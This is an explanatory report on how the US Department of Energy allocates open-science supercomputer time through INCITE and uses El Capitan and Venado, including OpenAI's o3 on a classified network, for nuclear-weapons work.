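# El Capitan, Venado and INCITE: classified and open AI computing at the US Department of Energy

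## How the Department of Energy came to run weapons computers and open-science computers

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and runs them under two separate arrangements. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, are used for open science, which is research done on unclassified systems and meant for publication. Scientists from almost any country can compete for time on them through the INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) program. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and Venado, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for US nuclear weapons. Both are now used for classified work, and Venado has run models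 from the AI company OpenAI since 2025.

The two groups use similar hardware. Each supercomputer consists of thousands of nodes, which are in effect powerful servers with their own processors and memory, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. Frontier has 9,856 nodes, each with one general-purpose processor and four graphics processors, the type of chip that also trains and runs AI models (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026, *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*). Hewlett Packard Enterprise and AMD supplied both Frontier and El Capitan. The groups differ in who may use the machines, what they may use them for, and how much the public learns afterward.

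After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and funded both nuclear weapons and basic physics. DOE inherited both tasks in 1977. Today the NNSA handles the weapons work, and a separate branch, the Office of Science, handles the basic research.

### Weapons without tests

Weapons designers had used computers since the 1940s, but they could check their calculations by exploding devices under the Nevada desert until the United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. The warheads stayed in service. Their plutonium, explosives and plastics change over decades, and replacement parts may come from a different factory or process than the originals. Someone still has to judge whether the warheads would work and whether they are safe to store and handle.

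The government responded with stockpile stewardship, which means keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable through simulation, laboratory experiments and old test data instead of explosive tests. NNSA (2024) dates both the Stockpile Stewardship Program and the program now called Advanced Simulation and Computing to 1995. The second program develops the weapons simulations and buys the computers that run them, which are shared by the three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The computing program's first landmark was a machine that could do a trillion calculations per second, and El Capitan is more than a million times as fast.

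These simulations need their own computers largely because of a legal category called Restricted Data. Section 11y of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most government secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them. A simulation of how an aged warhead would perform can therefore generate classified data as it runs, so the computer running it must be on a classified network, cut off from the internet and open only to people with a security clearance.

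### The Office of Science and the origin of INCITE

The Office of Science pays for two "leadership computing facilities", one at Oak Ridge (OLCF) and one at Argonne (ALCF). Frontier opened in 2022 as the fastest computer in the world, with a theoretical peak of about 2 exaflops, or 2 billion billion calculations per second. That figure is for the 64-bit arithmetic usual in physical simulation. The same chips are faster at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI models mostly use.

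DOE started INCITE in 2003. A year later Congress passed the DOE High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which Berrill and colleagues cite as the basis for the program's rule that access be competitive and merit-reviewed. The terms have changed little since. By 2008, according to archived answers to applicants from ASCR, the computing office within the Office of Science, the program was open to all researchers, including those in industry, and required them to make non-proprietary results available to DOE and the public in exchange for free computing time.

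INCITE allocates that time in node-hours. One node-hour is the use of one node for one hour, so a job that runs on 1,000 nodes for ten hours uses 10,000 node-hours.

### From proposal to published result

According to INCITE's FAQ, applicants do not need US citizenship, an American partner or DOE funding, and their research need not serve DOE's mission. OLCF, however, denies access to applicants under a US export rule that names Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and allows no work on behalf of those countries' nationals. Users at Argonne National Laboratory must certify on its *Acknowledgement Form* that they neither work for nor receive support from anyone on the US government's consolidated list of restricted and sanctioned parties.

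The harder condition is scale. Applicants must show that the work cannot run anywhere else, and in most cases that their production runs can make good use of a fifth or more of a machine. They argue this in a narrative of up to 15 pages, with a milestone table and measurements of how much faster their code runs on more nodes. The award covers only computer time and storage, so the team must already have money for salaries from elsewhere when it applies.

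Proposals then go through two reviews. In the one that counts most, panels of outside scientists judge merit and likely impact. According to its policy handbook, INCITE (2024) assigns each proposal a primary reviewer and two secondary ones, draws 10 to 15 percent of panelists from outside the United States, and keeps reviewers anonymous. Some proposals also go to a separate panel on data and AI. Meanwhile, computing specialists, at least one from each facility, assess whether the code is ready for the machine. AI projects must show that training or analysis runs efficiently at the requested size. A good readiness score is not enough to win an award, but a strong proposal with a bad score can end up with only a small trial allocation and advice to reapply.

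A committee of the facilities' directors and senior managers makes the final choice using the panels' rankings, and often grants fewer hours than a team requested. Every project also needs DOE's approval. An unsuccessful applicant can appeal against a procedural or clerical error, but not against the panel's scientific judgment.

INCITE controls up to 60 percent of the facilities' allocated time. Another 30 percent or so goes through the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which the Office of Science manages itself. According to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025), ALCC emphasizes work tied directly to DOE's mission, responses to national emergencies, and bringing in new users. The facility directors give out the last 10 percent at their discretion, throughout the year and mostly in small amounts. Future INCITE applicants use this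 time to adapt their code and collect the measurements they need.

Winners must then submit quarterly reports. If a report is one month late, Oak Ridge stops the project's jobs, and if it is three months late, Oak Ridge locks every member of the project out of all the facility's systems. Projects that use their hours too slowly also lose some of them. In OLCF's example, a project with a million hours that has used only 50,000 by May 1 loses 285,000 of its remaining hours.

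The duty to publish is looser. Oak Ridge's users promise "best efforts" to publish in an open scientific journal, an industry technical journal or conference proceedings, and INCITE expects them to acknowledge the program when they do. INCITE posts a fact sheet on each award whether or not the users publish, so outsiders can look up who has time on Frontier, and for what, before any results appear.

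### What INCITE users may not run

INCITE describes its machines as for "unclassified supercomputing", but unclassified does not always mean public. The rules are easier to understand if we distinguish three levels.

| Level | What it covers | On the INCITE machines |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Research with results meant for publication | The normal case, free of charge |
| Sensitive but unclassified | Company secrets, export-controlled software, personal data, some nuclear information | Depends on the kind of data and on the facility |
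| Classified | Restricted Data, and national security information that officials have classified by executive order | Forbidden |

The broadest government category at the middle level is controlled unclassified information, which UCOR, a DOE cleanup contractor at Oak Ridge, defines as unclassified information that a law or policy requires to be safeguarded. A narrower category is unclassified controlled nuclear information. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*, it includes the design of nuclear production facilities, the security measures that protect them, and weapons information that was once Restricted Data. A declassified fact about a warhead can therefore still be withheld from the public.

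Berrill and colleagues give applicants a list of what the facilities cannot have on their systems:

- personally identifiable information
- classified information or national security information
- unclassified controlled nuclear information
- naval nuclear propulsion information
- information about the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or other weapons of mass destruction

The last item restricts work by subject, so weapons development would be prohibited on Frontier even if every number in the calculation were unclassified.

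The two facilities apply these rules somewhat differently. OLCF prohibits national security information outright. It allows export-controlled codes if its export control office has approved them and the users have signed a sensitive-data agreement, and it has a separate, closed file system for projects that handle health records or data under the arms-export rules. ALCF's *Data Policy* prohibits export-controlled codes altogether. Its wording on sensitive and national security information is less strict than OLCF's, forbidding such data "unless documented and approved" by the project's leader and the facility's leadership. Read literally, this exception would cover weapons design. It seems much more likely to be meant for data such as health records, since Berrill and colleagues list no exceptions and tell applicants that federal law regulates what the systems may be used for.

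Companies can keep their results private if they pay the full cost of the machine time, but they go through the same peer review and file the same reports as other projects. Using proprietary or export-controlled software does not make a project proprietary, so a university team can run commercial code and still get its hours free.

Even approved sensitive work runs on a shared machine. OLCF's *Rules of Use for Sensitive Data* (2024) warn users that foreign nationals may be on the system while their code is running, although the system restricts each user to their own part of it. A project that wants the machine to itself must reserve every node for the whole period. At Argonne, files are by default readable by other users, and staff with administrator rights can open any file without leaving an audit trail. These conditions hardly matter for astrophysics but would be unacceptable for Restricted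 Data, so DOE could not simply lend the weapons designers a share of Frontier.

### The 2026 awards and the terms for 2027

On November 17, 2025, INCITE (2025) announced 75 projects for 2026, out of 143 proposals that together requested more than 141 million node-hours. (Berrill and colleagues count 142 proposals; the difference affects nothing below.) Their breakdown by machine includes Polaris, an older and much smaller system at Argonne:

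| Machine | Projects | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 50 | 82 million | 37 million |
| Aurora | 37 | 53 million | 29.3 million |
| Polaris | 15 | 6.9 million | 2.45 million |

Some projects have time on more than one machine. Applicants requested about twice as much computing time as INCITE had available, compared with more than three times as much in the 2020 round, according to Berkeley Lab. New proposals succeeded 46 percent of the time, above the historical rate of a quarter to a third that INCITE reports. Reviewers rated 88 percent of all proposals, or about 125, as meritorious, so roughly 50 teams with meritorious proposals received no time.

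Several of the awards are for AI. One project, led by Rama Ranganathan at the University of Chicago, aims to design new proteins from prompts in ordinary language. It has 550,000 node-hours on Aurora and another 90,000 on Polaris. Anouar Benali of the company Qubit Pharmaceuticals received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) for drugs that target RNA, and a University of Michigan team received a million node-hours for foundation models of materials. Other projects combine AI with simulation. Robert Hager of Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory received a million node-hours on Aurora and 250,000 on Polaris to help predict conditions inside fusion reactors using AI.

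The protein award of 550,000 node-hours equals about 52 hours on all 10,624 of Aurora's nodes. The team would normally use fewer nodes at a time. On a fifth of the machine, the scale INCITE looks for, the award would last about 11 days, which the team can spread over the year. The award is below Aurora's median of 780,000 node-hours and makes up just under 2 percent of INCITE's time on the machine. It is still valuable, as Berrill and colleagues estimate that an average award is worth several million dollars.

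Staff of the NNSA laboratories compete in the same rounds. Mitchell Wood of Sandia received a million node-hours on Frontier, 200,000 on Aurora and 300,000 on Polaris for 2026 to study how ions move in radiation-tolerant alloys. His project is unclassified and has the same review and reporting requirements as the others. The two systems are thus divided by type of work, and one laboratory can have staff who use either.

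For 2027, INCITE has dropped Polaris, leaving Frontier and Aurora, and has moved the start of awards from January to February 1. In its call for proposals, INCITE expects to grant 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per machine and tells teams that want more to discuss it with the program first. Applicants must now also flag any need for unusual services, such as real-time computing. Polaris had been the preferred machine for such work and for smaller awards of 100,000 to 250,000 node-hours, so its removal probably hurts small AI and data projects most. Some may fit better in ALCC, which still offered Polaris in its 2026–2027 call.

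INCITE's call for 2027 proposals closed on June 15, 2026, and the program aimed to notify applicants in early November. It appears not to have published the winners by early December.

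## El Capitan: open test runs, then classified work, 2024 to 2026

El Capitan ran unclassified research for less than a year. While Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) was installing and testing it, a few teams with outside members ran problems on the whole machine. In March 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network. Most of what the public knows about its performance on real problems comes from before the move.

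### The machine

El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. It draws about 35 of the 85 megawatts that Livermore's computing site can supply. Each of its 11,136 nodes holds four AMD chips called accelerated processing units (APUs), which combine a general-purpose processor and a graphics processor in one package.

On Frontier, the two types of processor have separate memories. Simulation codes usually do some steps on one and some on the other, so programmers have to move data between them, which takes time and can mean storing the same numbers twice. The two halves of an APU share memory. In Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*, Livermore's computing technology chief, Bronis de Supinski, expects significant efficiency gains from this.

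The same design also suits AI work. The graphics half of the chip is fast at low-precision arithmetic, and the shared memory, which totals 5.43 petabytes across the machine, can hold large models and datasets. Storage units nicknamed Rabbits sit next to the nodes, so a job can pass data between a simulation and a machine-learning program without going through the slower main file system.

How fast the machine is depends heavily on the task. HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* gives its scores on three standard tests:

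| Test | Type of work | Score in exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| High Performance Linpack | Solving equations in 64-bit arithmetic; the basis of the TOP500 ranking | 1.742 |
| HPL-MxP | Similar equations, with much of the work at lower precision | 16.7 |
| High Performance Conjugate Gradients | Memory-heavy work, closer to many real simulations | 0.017 |

The last score is about 1 percent of the first, which helps explain why Livermore cared so much about memory. The low-precision score shows the hardware's potential for AI, although the test does not run an AI model.

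El Capitan became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024 with a score of 1.742 exaflops (see table), and had reached 1.809 a year later. In June 2026 it fell to second place behind LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). El Capitan was still second in November, when LineShine's score was 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

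### From delivery to classified use

LeGendre and Bertsch (2025), in *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary*, give the fullest chronology. The first nodes arrived in March 2024, administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on an unclassified network. Livermore accepted the machine in October. Officials dedicated it to national security at a ceremony in January 2025, but it went on running unclassified jobs until the middle of March. After the move came six months of preparation, and classified production work began in September 2025, according to LLNL. (LLNL's annual report puts the end of the unclassified runs in March 2024. This must be a misprint for 2025, since the nodes were only starting to arrive then.)

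One purpose of the open period was to show that the weapons program's codes worked. Livermore had to run at least three of them on unclassified problems. One of these codes, Ares, simulated a fluid instability on a grid of 97.5 billion cells. It ran four times as fast on 2,048 nodes of El Capitan as on 4,096 nodes of Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship.

### The tsunami forecast

The best-known outside project concerns the Cascadia subduction zone, a 1,000-kilometer fault system off the Pacific coast between northern California and British Columbia. A large earthquake there could send waves ashore in under ten minutes. In *Real-time Bayesian inference at extreme scale*, Henneking, Camier and colleagues (2025) sought to infer the seafloor's motion from pressure readings taken there, then use it to predict the height of the waves. They represented the motion at 2.4 million points over 420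 seconds, which gave about a billion unknowns. Standard methods would take about 50 years on 512 graphics processors.

The team's shortcut works because, in the wave equations it used, the same push on the seafloor always produces the same pressure signal, shifted in time to match when the push happens. The team therefore needs one large wave calculation for each of 600 sensors, instead of one for each of the roughly 250,000 readings the sensors produce over 420 seconds. It can do all these calculations before any earthquake happens.

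On March 2, 2025, the team tested how far that advance work could scale by running a simulation with 55.5 trillion degrees of freedom (the numbers the computer has to solve for) on 43,520 of El Capitan's APUs. In a separate test on a problem of fixed size, the code ran about 101 times faster on 128 times as many APUs. Once the advance work is done, a small system can turn sensor readings into a forecast in 0.2 seconds.

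The project won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize, the top award in supercomputing, but it is not yet a working warning system. The team tested it on a simulated magnitude 8.7 earthquake, using a hypothetical network of 600 sensors.

### The rocket exhaust

A team led by Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech and Florian Schäfer of New York University simulated the exhaust of 33 rocket engines firing together, an arrangement based on SpaceX's Super Heavy booster. When engines are close together, their plumes can push hot gas back toward the base of the rocket and damage it.

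Shock waves make this hard to simulate because they are far thinner than a grid cell. Conventional methods often blur the small eddies in the gas along with the shocks. Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating many-engine spacecraft*, add an extra pressure term to the equations, which spreads each shock smoothly over a few cells and preserves the eddies. They found that this method was about four times as fast as an optimized conventional one and up to 5.7 times as energy-efficient.

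The team used more than 100 trillion grid points on El Capitan. Each point has five quantities (density, energy and momentum in three directions), which gives 500 trillion degrees of freedom. LLNL's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025) opens with more than a quadrillion degrees of freedom, but the team reached that on Frontier. Bryngelson told LLNL that no other machine could run a problem of this size at full resolution "without compromises". Frontier ran a larger problem, so El Capitan's advantage was probably the efficiency of its shared memory.

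### The protein structures

Only the third project used AI. OpenFold3 is an openly licensed alternative to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Laboratories have measured too few structures to train such a model well, so developers also train it on predictions from an existing model, a technique known as distillation. AlphaFold's terms prohibit this use of its predictions.

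Livermore staff and AMD engineers built a system called ElMerFold to produce the predictions with OpenFold instead. They used El Capitan and a smaller related machine, Tuolumne, to generate more than 41 million structures for training OpenFold3, LLNL reports. LLNL (2025) says ElMerFold produced more than 2,400 structures a second on El Capitan and cut an eight-day computation to about 11 hours. The resulting models are public.

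### How the teams got time without INCITE

INCITE's call for proposals and outside review do not cover NNSA machines, and these teams got time much more informally. Stefan Henneking of the University of Texas at Austin, who led the tsunami paper, had once interned at Livermore. At a conference in November 2024, he ran into Tzanio Kolev, a Livermore mathematician he knew, who suggested trying El Capitan, according to LLNL's *Tsunami Forecasting Goes Exascale* (2026). Less than four months later, they were running on the full system. INCITE applicants wait longer than that between the June deadline and the start of their awards.

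The rocket team also got access to El Capitan through earlier work with Livermore researchers, while the protein project was largely Livermore's own. Contacts seem to have mattered a great deal, though the teams had also shown on other machines that their codes could run at scale. The tsunami team, for example, had computing time at a DOE center in Berkeley through ALCC, the Office of Science's other allocation program.

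Livermore got a thorough test of its new machine in return. Scott Futral, a group leader in its computing division, said the rocket runs exposed hardware and software problems that appear only when a job uses the full machine. Most of the effort went into debugging, and the simulation itself was fairly short. The protein runs also helped staff find faults in the new storage units.

Some open work continued on El Capitan after it moved to the classified network. LLNL says that only part of the rocket work preceded the move, and that the team worked with Livermore and Hewlett Packard Enterprise staff to use the machine there. Perhaps people with clearances ran the team's public code on its behalf.

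### Who uses El Capitan now, and who uses Tuolumne

All three NNSA laboratories run simulations on El Capitan and get time on it through a process called the Advanced Technology Computing Campaign. LeGendre and Bertsch describe a new version, agreed with the leaders of the Advanced Simulation and Computing program, that is meant to reduce administrative work for regular users. LeGendre and Bertsch do not give each laboratory's share or explain who chooses between competing requests. INCITE, by contrast, publishes the name of every winning project and its hours.

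According to LLNL, El Capitan can run 3,000 three-dimensional weapons problems a day at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution. Designers previously relied more on simulations in one or two dimensions, which need less computing power but leave out effects that are not symmetrical.

Tuolumne remains unclassified. *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), an article in Livermore's own magazine, Science & Technology Review, describes it as the main machine for the laboratory's unclassified research in areas such as energy security, astrophysics and treatments for disease. Tuolumne uses the same APUs as El Capitan and peaks at nearly 300 petaflops, about a tenth of El Capitan's speed but more than Sierra's. Because it serves Livermore's research, outsiders probably need a collaborator at the laboratory to use it. A third system, RZAdams, is also unclassified, but its work includes conventional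 weapons.

### Which AI uses exist so far

NNSA's intended AI uses for El Capitan include materials discovery, design optimization, digital twins (virtual copies of physical systems) and assistants trained on classified data. There is much less public evidence for these uses than for the machine's ability to run AI at scale.

Henneking and colleagues call their tsunami forecaster a digital twin, but it solves physical equations without machine learning. In design optimization, Livermore demonstrated AI agents for fusion research at a conference in November 2025. In its account of the event, the lab did not report how many fusion targets the agents designed or whether the designs were any good. The protein run was a real demonstration backed by numbers, but it was biology done on an open network.

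Outsiders could hardly expect to see results from assistants trained on classified data, and the best-documented use of language models on an NNSA supercomputer is on Venado, with models from OpenAI. Livermore was still developing its own plans in mid-2026. In *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026), a Livermore official discussing Lynx, a newer cluster, told Nextgov/FCW that the laboratory was still "trying to figure out how we can use AI" in its workloads.

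### How a surrogate model works

Design optimization often relies on a surrogate, a model that learns to imitate a slow simulation and then gives approximate answers almost instantly. It can replace a whole simulation or just one expensive part, such as the calculation of how hot material absorbs radiation. The usual procedure is:

1. Researchers run the full simulation many times, varying the inputs across the range they care about.
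2. They train a neural network to predict the simulation's outputs from its inputs, but keep some of the runs out of the training data.
3. They compare the network's predictions with those held-back runs, looking at the worst errors as well as the average.
4. They use the network to search through a very large number of possible designs.
5. They run the full simulation on the most promising designs. Where the two disagree, they add the new runs to the training data and repeat the process.

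The first step can take a lot of computing time. If a surrogate needed 10,000 examples, El Capitan could produce them in a little over three days at standard resolution or in about two months at high resolution.

Checking a surrogate against held-back simulation runs measures its accuracy only within the range the researchers sampled, and an unusual design may fall outside that range. The surrogate also inherits any mistakes in the simulation it imitates, so researchers still need experiments. They can test fusion predictions by firing a laser at a real target, but for a complete nuclear weapon they have only partial experiments and old test data.

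Some problems do not suit surrogates. Henneking and colleagues rejected one for the tsunami forecast because each training example would have taken about an hour on 512 graphics processors, and there were a billion inputs to vary. Specialized neural networks can be trained on fewer examples if a few patterns explain most of the output, but the seafloor readings have no such structure. The team's exact method was also fast enough without a surrogate.

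### Does virtual testing weaken the test ban?

Some critics object to any simulation of nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which the United States has signed but not ratified, prohibits nuclear explosions but not computer models of them. India refused to sign, partly because it argued that the nuclear powers could keep improving their weapons in the laboratory. On this view, simulation preserves the advantage of countries with large archives of test data and gives other countries less reason to accept limits.

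NNSA replies that El Capitan lets the United States keep a credible deterrent without explosive tests while upholding arms control agreements. This argument has some merit, because a government that trusts its simulations has less reason to resume testing.

The reply is weaker on new weapons. Rob Neely, who directs weapons simulation at Livermore, told Science & Technology Review that the country might need to field a weapon quickly to fill a gap in its deterrent, and that simulation would then be key to "rapidly converging to a viable design". The lab is also developing the W87-1, which it calls the first modern warhead to be 100 percent newly manufactured, and expects better design tools to help certify it without an explosive test. The critics are right that simulation is used for more than maintaining old warheads. It is much harder to show that this has encouraged proliferation. The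 countries that have tested openly since the treaty opened for signature are India, Pakistan and North Korea, and all three had rivals and security motives of their own.

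## Venado and the OpenAI models, 2024 to 2026

Venado, at Los Alamos, moved from open research to classified work in the same year as El Capitan. That year the laboratory also installed OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The fullest public account is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating published in April 2026 after visiting the laboratory in January.

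### The first year of open research

Hewlett Packard Enterprise delivered Venado in March 2024, and Los Alamos held the opening ceremony on April 15. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos* (2024), the machine has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which pair a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor. It also has 920 Grace CPU chips, which have no graphics processor and can run simulation codes that have not been adapted for graphics processors. At the launch, the laboratory's partners talked mainly about materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics.

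One early project, led by Danny Perez, modeled the forces between atoms. To simulate a material, researchers need a formula that gives the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. Quantum calculations give accurate energies but are very slow, so researchers train a faster model to imitate them. Perez's team automated the retraining of these models. Its software finds arrangements of atoms missing from the training data and runs new quantum calculations on them. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) reports that the software ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day, enough to produce a new model within 24 hours. Without Venado, each model would have taken weeks.

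A second team, led by Dan O'Malley and Hari Viswanathan, trained a model to predict how and when materials break. Most earlier scientific models had fewer than a million parameters (adjustable numbers) and needed retraining for each material. The team's largest model had 3 billion and covered tungsten, steel, aluminum, shale and PBX, a type of high explosive. In part three of the same series, Los Alamos National Laboratory called the preliminary results promising but gave no error rates. The team also found that models with only millions of parameters sometimes performed well on several materials.

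### Why a 10-exaflop machine ranks about 20th

Keating gives Venado's speed as about 10 exaflops and its world rank as 22nd. The two numbers look inconsistent, since El Capitan ranks second with less than 2 exaflops.

The explanation is that the ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, while the 10 exaflops figure appears to be for less precise 8-bit arithmetic. That figure works out to about 4 petaflops for each of the 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, which matches Nvidia's 8-bit rating for this type of chip, assuming a shortcut that skips some of the zeros. In 64-bit arithmetic, each chip peaks at about 0.067 petaflops, so together they peak at less than 0.2 exaflops, roughly a tenth of El Capitan's score.

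The 10 exaflops is also a theoretical maximum, so it is not comparable with the 16.7 exaflops that El Capitan achieved in a low-precision test. Venado ranked 19th in August 2025, according to NNSA (2025), and later fell to 22nd, probably only because faster machines had joined the list.

### The agreement of January 2025

OpenAI announced its agreement with the national laboratories on January 30, 2025, at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the Trump administration, which had taken office ten days earlier. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company committed to working with Microsoft, then its preferred supplier of computing power, to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. Researchers at all three NNSA laboratories would share it. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national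 labs* (2025) presents the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the new administration.

OpenAI and Los Alamos described the models' purpose differently. OpenAI listed mostly civilian uses, including work on disease, energy, the power grid and fundamental physics. It discussed nuclear security in a separate paragraph, as work to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to secure nuclear materials and weapons. For that work it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. In a statement that day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the models were for national security research and that Venado would move to a classified network. OpenAI did not mention the move. Neither said whether OpenAI's reviewers could veto a use or only advise against it.

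### The weights arrive

In May 2025, according to Vox, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied them could run o3 on suitable hardware without OpenAI's permission or monitoring, which probably explains the guards.

The weights of even a very large model can fit on a single portable drive. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a trillion weights stored at two bytes each would take up two terabytes. Once the weights are on Venado, its graphics processors use them to calculate answers without relying on OpenAI's computers. Staff type questions at their desktop computers, much as they would with the public ChatGPT.

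### When Venado changed networks

Public accounts conflict on when Venado moved to a classified network. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory described the move as still to come. On May 1, the laboratory wrote of Venado "as it moves to a classified network" and quoted Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, as saying the move "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security*, a Los Alamos newsletter item from June 11, 2025, adds little because it reuses the January text.

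On August 28, NNSA and the laboratory announced that Venado was running OpenAI's models "after moving to a classified network earlier this year". The trade publication ExecutiveGov dates the move to early 2025, but Vox dates it to August.

Early 2025 seems too early for the move, since the laboratory still described it in the present tense in May. Perhaps the work began in the spring and Keating's date is when classified use started, or when NNSA announced it. El Capitan needed six months between leaving its open network and starting classified production, so a gap of a few months would not be surprising.

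According to Keating, scientists used the system for a wide range of research during o3's first three months there, before Venado changed networks in August. If Venado had already changed networks by May, scientists may never have used o3 there for open science.

### What the model can reach, and what leaves

A model on a closed network starts with what it learned in training at OpenAI. Users can type classified information into it, and other software can supply it with classified documents. It cannot search the web, so staff have to copy in any recent papers they want it to use.

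Keating writes that the chatbot has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons, though it may not have access to all of it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, showed him a library of magnetic tapes with data too sensitive to keep on an accessible network. Even on a classified network, people are supposed to see only what their work requires. An assistant that searches documents has to apply the same limits, or it could reveal one project's secrets to someone on another. The laboratory and OpenAI have not said in their announcements how they handle this.

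They also have not said whether anyone has trained o3 further on classified data. Keating reports that the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests are now training data for AI, but he does not name the model. The laboratories could be training smaller, specialized networks of their own. If they did retrain o3 on Restricted Data, they would probably have to treat the new weights as Restricted Data, and OpenAI could not simply take them back.

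The network has no internet connection, so OpenAI does not receive questions and answers from it as it can from an ordinary online service, and loses a useful source of feedback. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tried its models on their own problems and gave structured feedback for developing later models. Scientists cannot share classified questions this way. OpenAI's cleared researchers must learn something about the classified uses to review them, but the law bars them from passing classified details to colleagues without clearance. It is not public whether the company receives unclassified reports, such as counts of users or types of error.

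Updates have to come in by hand or through some other controlled transfer, and an installed model can quickly fall behind. In its August announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Neither organization announced a schedule for replacing o3.

### Who uses it, and how much

The users are researchers with clearances at the three NNSA laboratories. Two figures in the announcements could mislead readers about how many there are. OpenAI mentions about 15,000 scientists, but that is its estimate for all the national laboratories. Los Alamos refers to "hundreds of applications" of OpenAI models across the laboratories, but it was already using that phrase in January 2025, months before the weights arrived, so those applications must have run elsewhere.

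Laboratory staff also have AI tools outside Venado. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a private copy of ChatGPT that Sandia set up in its own section of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where employees can ask sensitive but unclassified questions. On Venado, by contrast, Los Alamos has the model weights on its own machine.

Grider told Keating that demand for the model on Venado was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he said. In late 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory marked a year of the partnership by reporting increased use of "super intelligence models" on Venado. The laboratory uses "Super Intelligence" as a heading for AI news in general, including a staff hackathon and a method for detecting attacks on AI systems.

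### The stated uses

NNSA and Los Alamos gave two examples in August 2025: studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". Plutonium slowly damages itself as its atoms decay, releasing helium and knocking neighboring atoms out of place. The government needs to know how long the plutonium cores of its warheads will remain reliable. A language model could help by writing simulation code, searching decades of reports or suggesting experiments, but it could not replace the physical simulations or the measurements on old plutonium.

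The biological work builds on an earlier joint study of whether AI could help novices carry out laboratory procedures, including using *E. coli* to produce and purify insulin. OpenAI provided the models and Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the experiments. The partners found ways AI can improve a novice's skills, for both useful and potentially malicious purposes. Tests like this help developers decide which requests a model should refuse. A classified network might allow tests with more dangerous material, although neither partner has given details.

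Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting administrator, named broader uses of AI across the agency, including analyzing diagnostic data, improving the design of experiments and running facilities better. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, suggested in his interview with Keating that AI could help find a high explosive that would not go off when dropped, or one made without toxic chemicals. He suggested it could also make weapon components cheaper and easier to manufacture.

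Safer explosives fit OpenAI's description of securing nuclear weapons fairly well, but cheaper components fit less well because they could also make it easier to build more weapons. Lang was discussing possibilities, though, and neither NNSA nor OpenAI has reported using o3 for either purpose.

Other software does some of the work that is easily credited to o3. Grider told Keating that the laboratory can give a simulated weapon a "disease" and then blow it up a thousand different ways. He was describing physics simulation, which weapons laboratories used long before chatbots existed. No published result yet shows how much o3 has improved or sped up such work.

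### The open projects that lost the machine

Vox reports that the network move cut off a number of scientific projects that were still under way, but does not name them or say how many there were. Perez's materials group and its partners in Germany had wanted to train a single model for any material, and O'Malley's materials team had wanted to extend its fracture model to more materials and tasks. It is not clear whether either project was affected. O'Malley's team had run most of its physics simulations on Chicoma, a Los Alamos machine reserved for open science, so it had an alternative to Venado.

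Chadwick said the plan had always been to move Venado to the secure network. Los Alamos did not mention that plan when it launched the machine in April 2024, though it said Venado would serve national security as well as basic research. Scientists inside the laboratory may well have known about the plan, but Chadwick's remark about the speed of the move suggests that some had less time than they expected.

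INCITE users do not face this risk, since Frontier and Aurora run only unclassified work. At Los Alamos, the loss of open computing time was one reason for ordering two more machines, Mission and Vision. NNSA (2026) still described them as plans in July.

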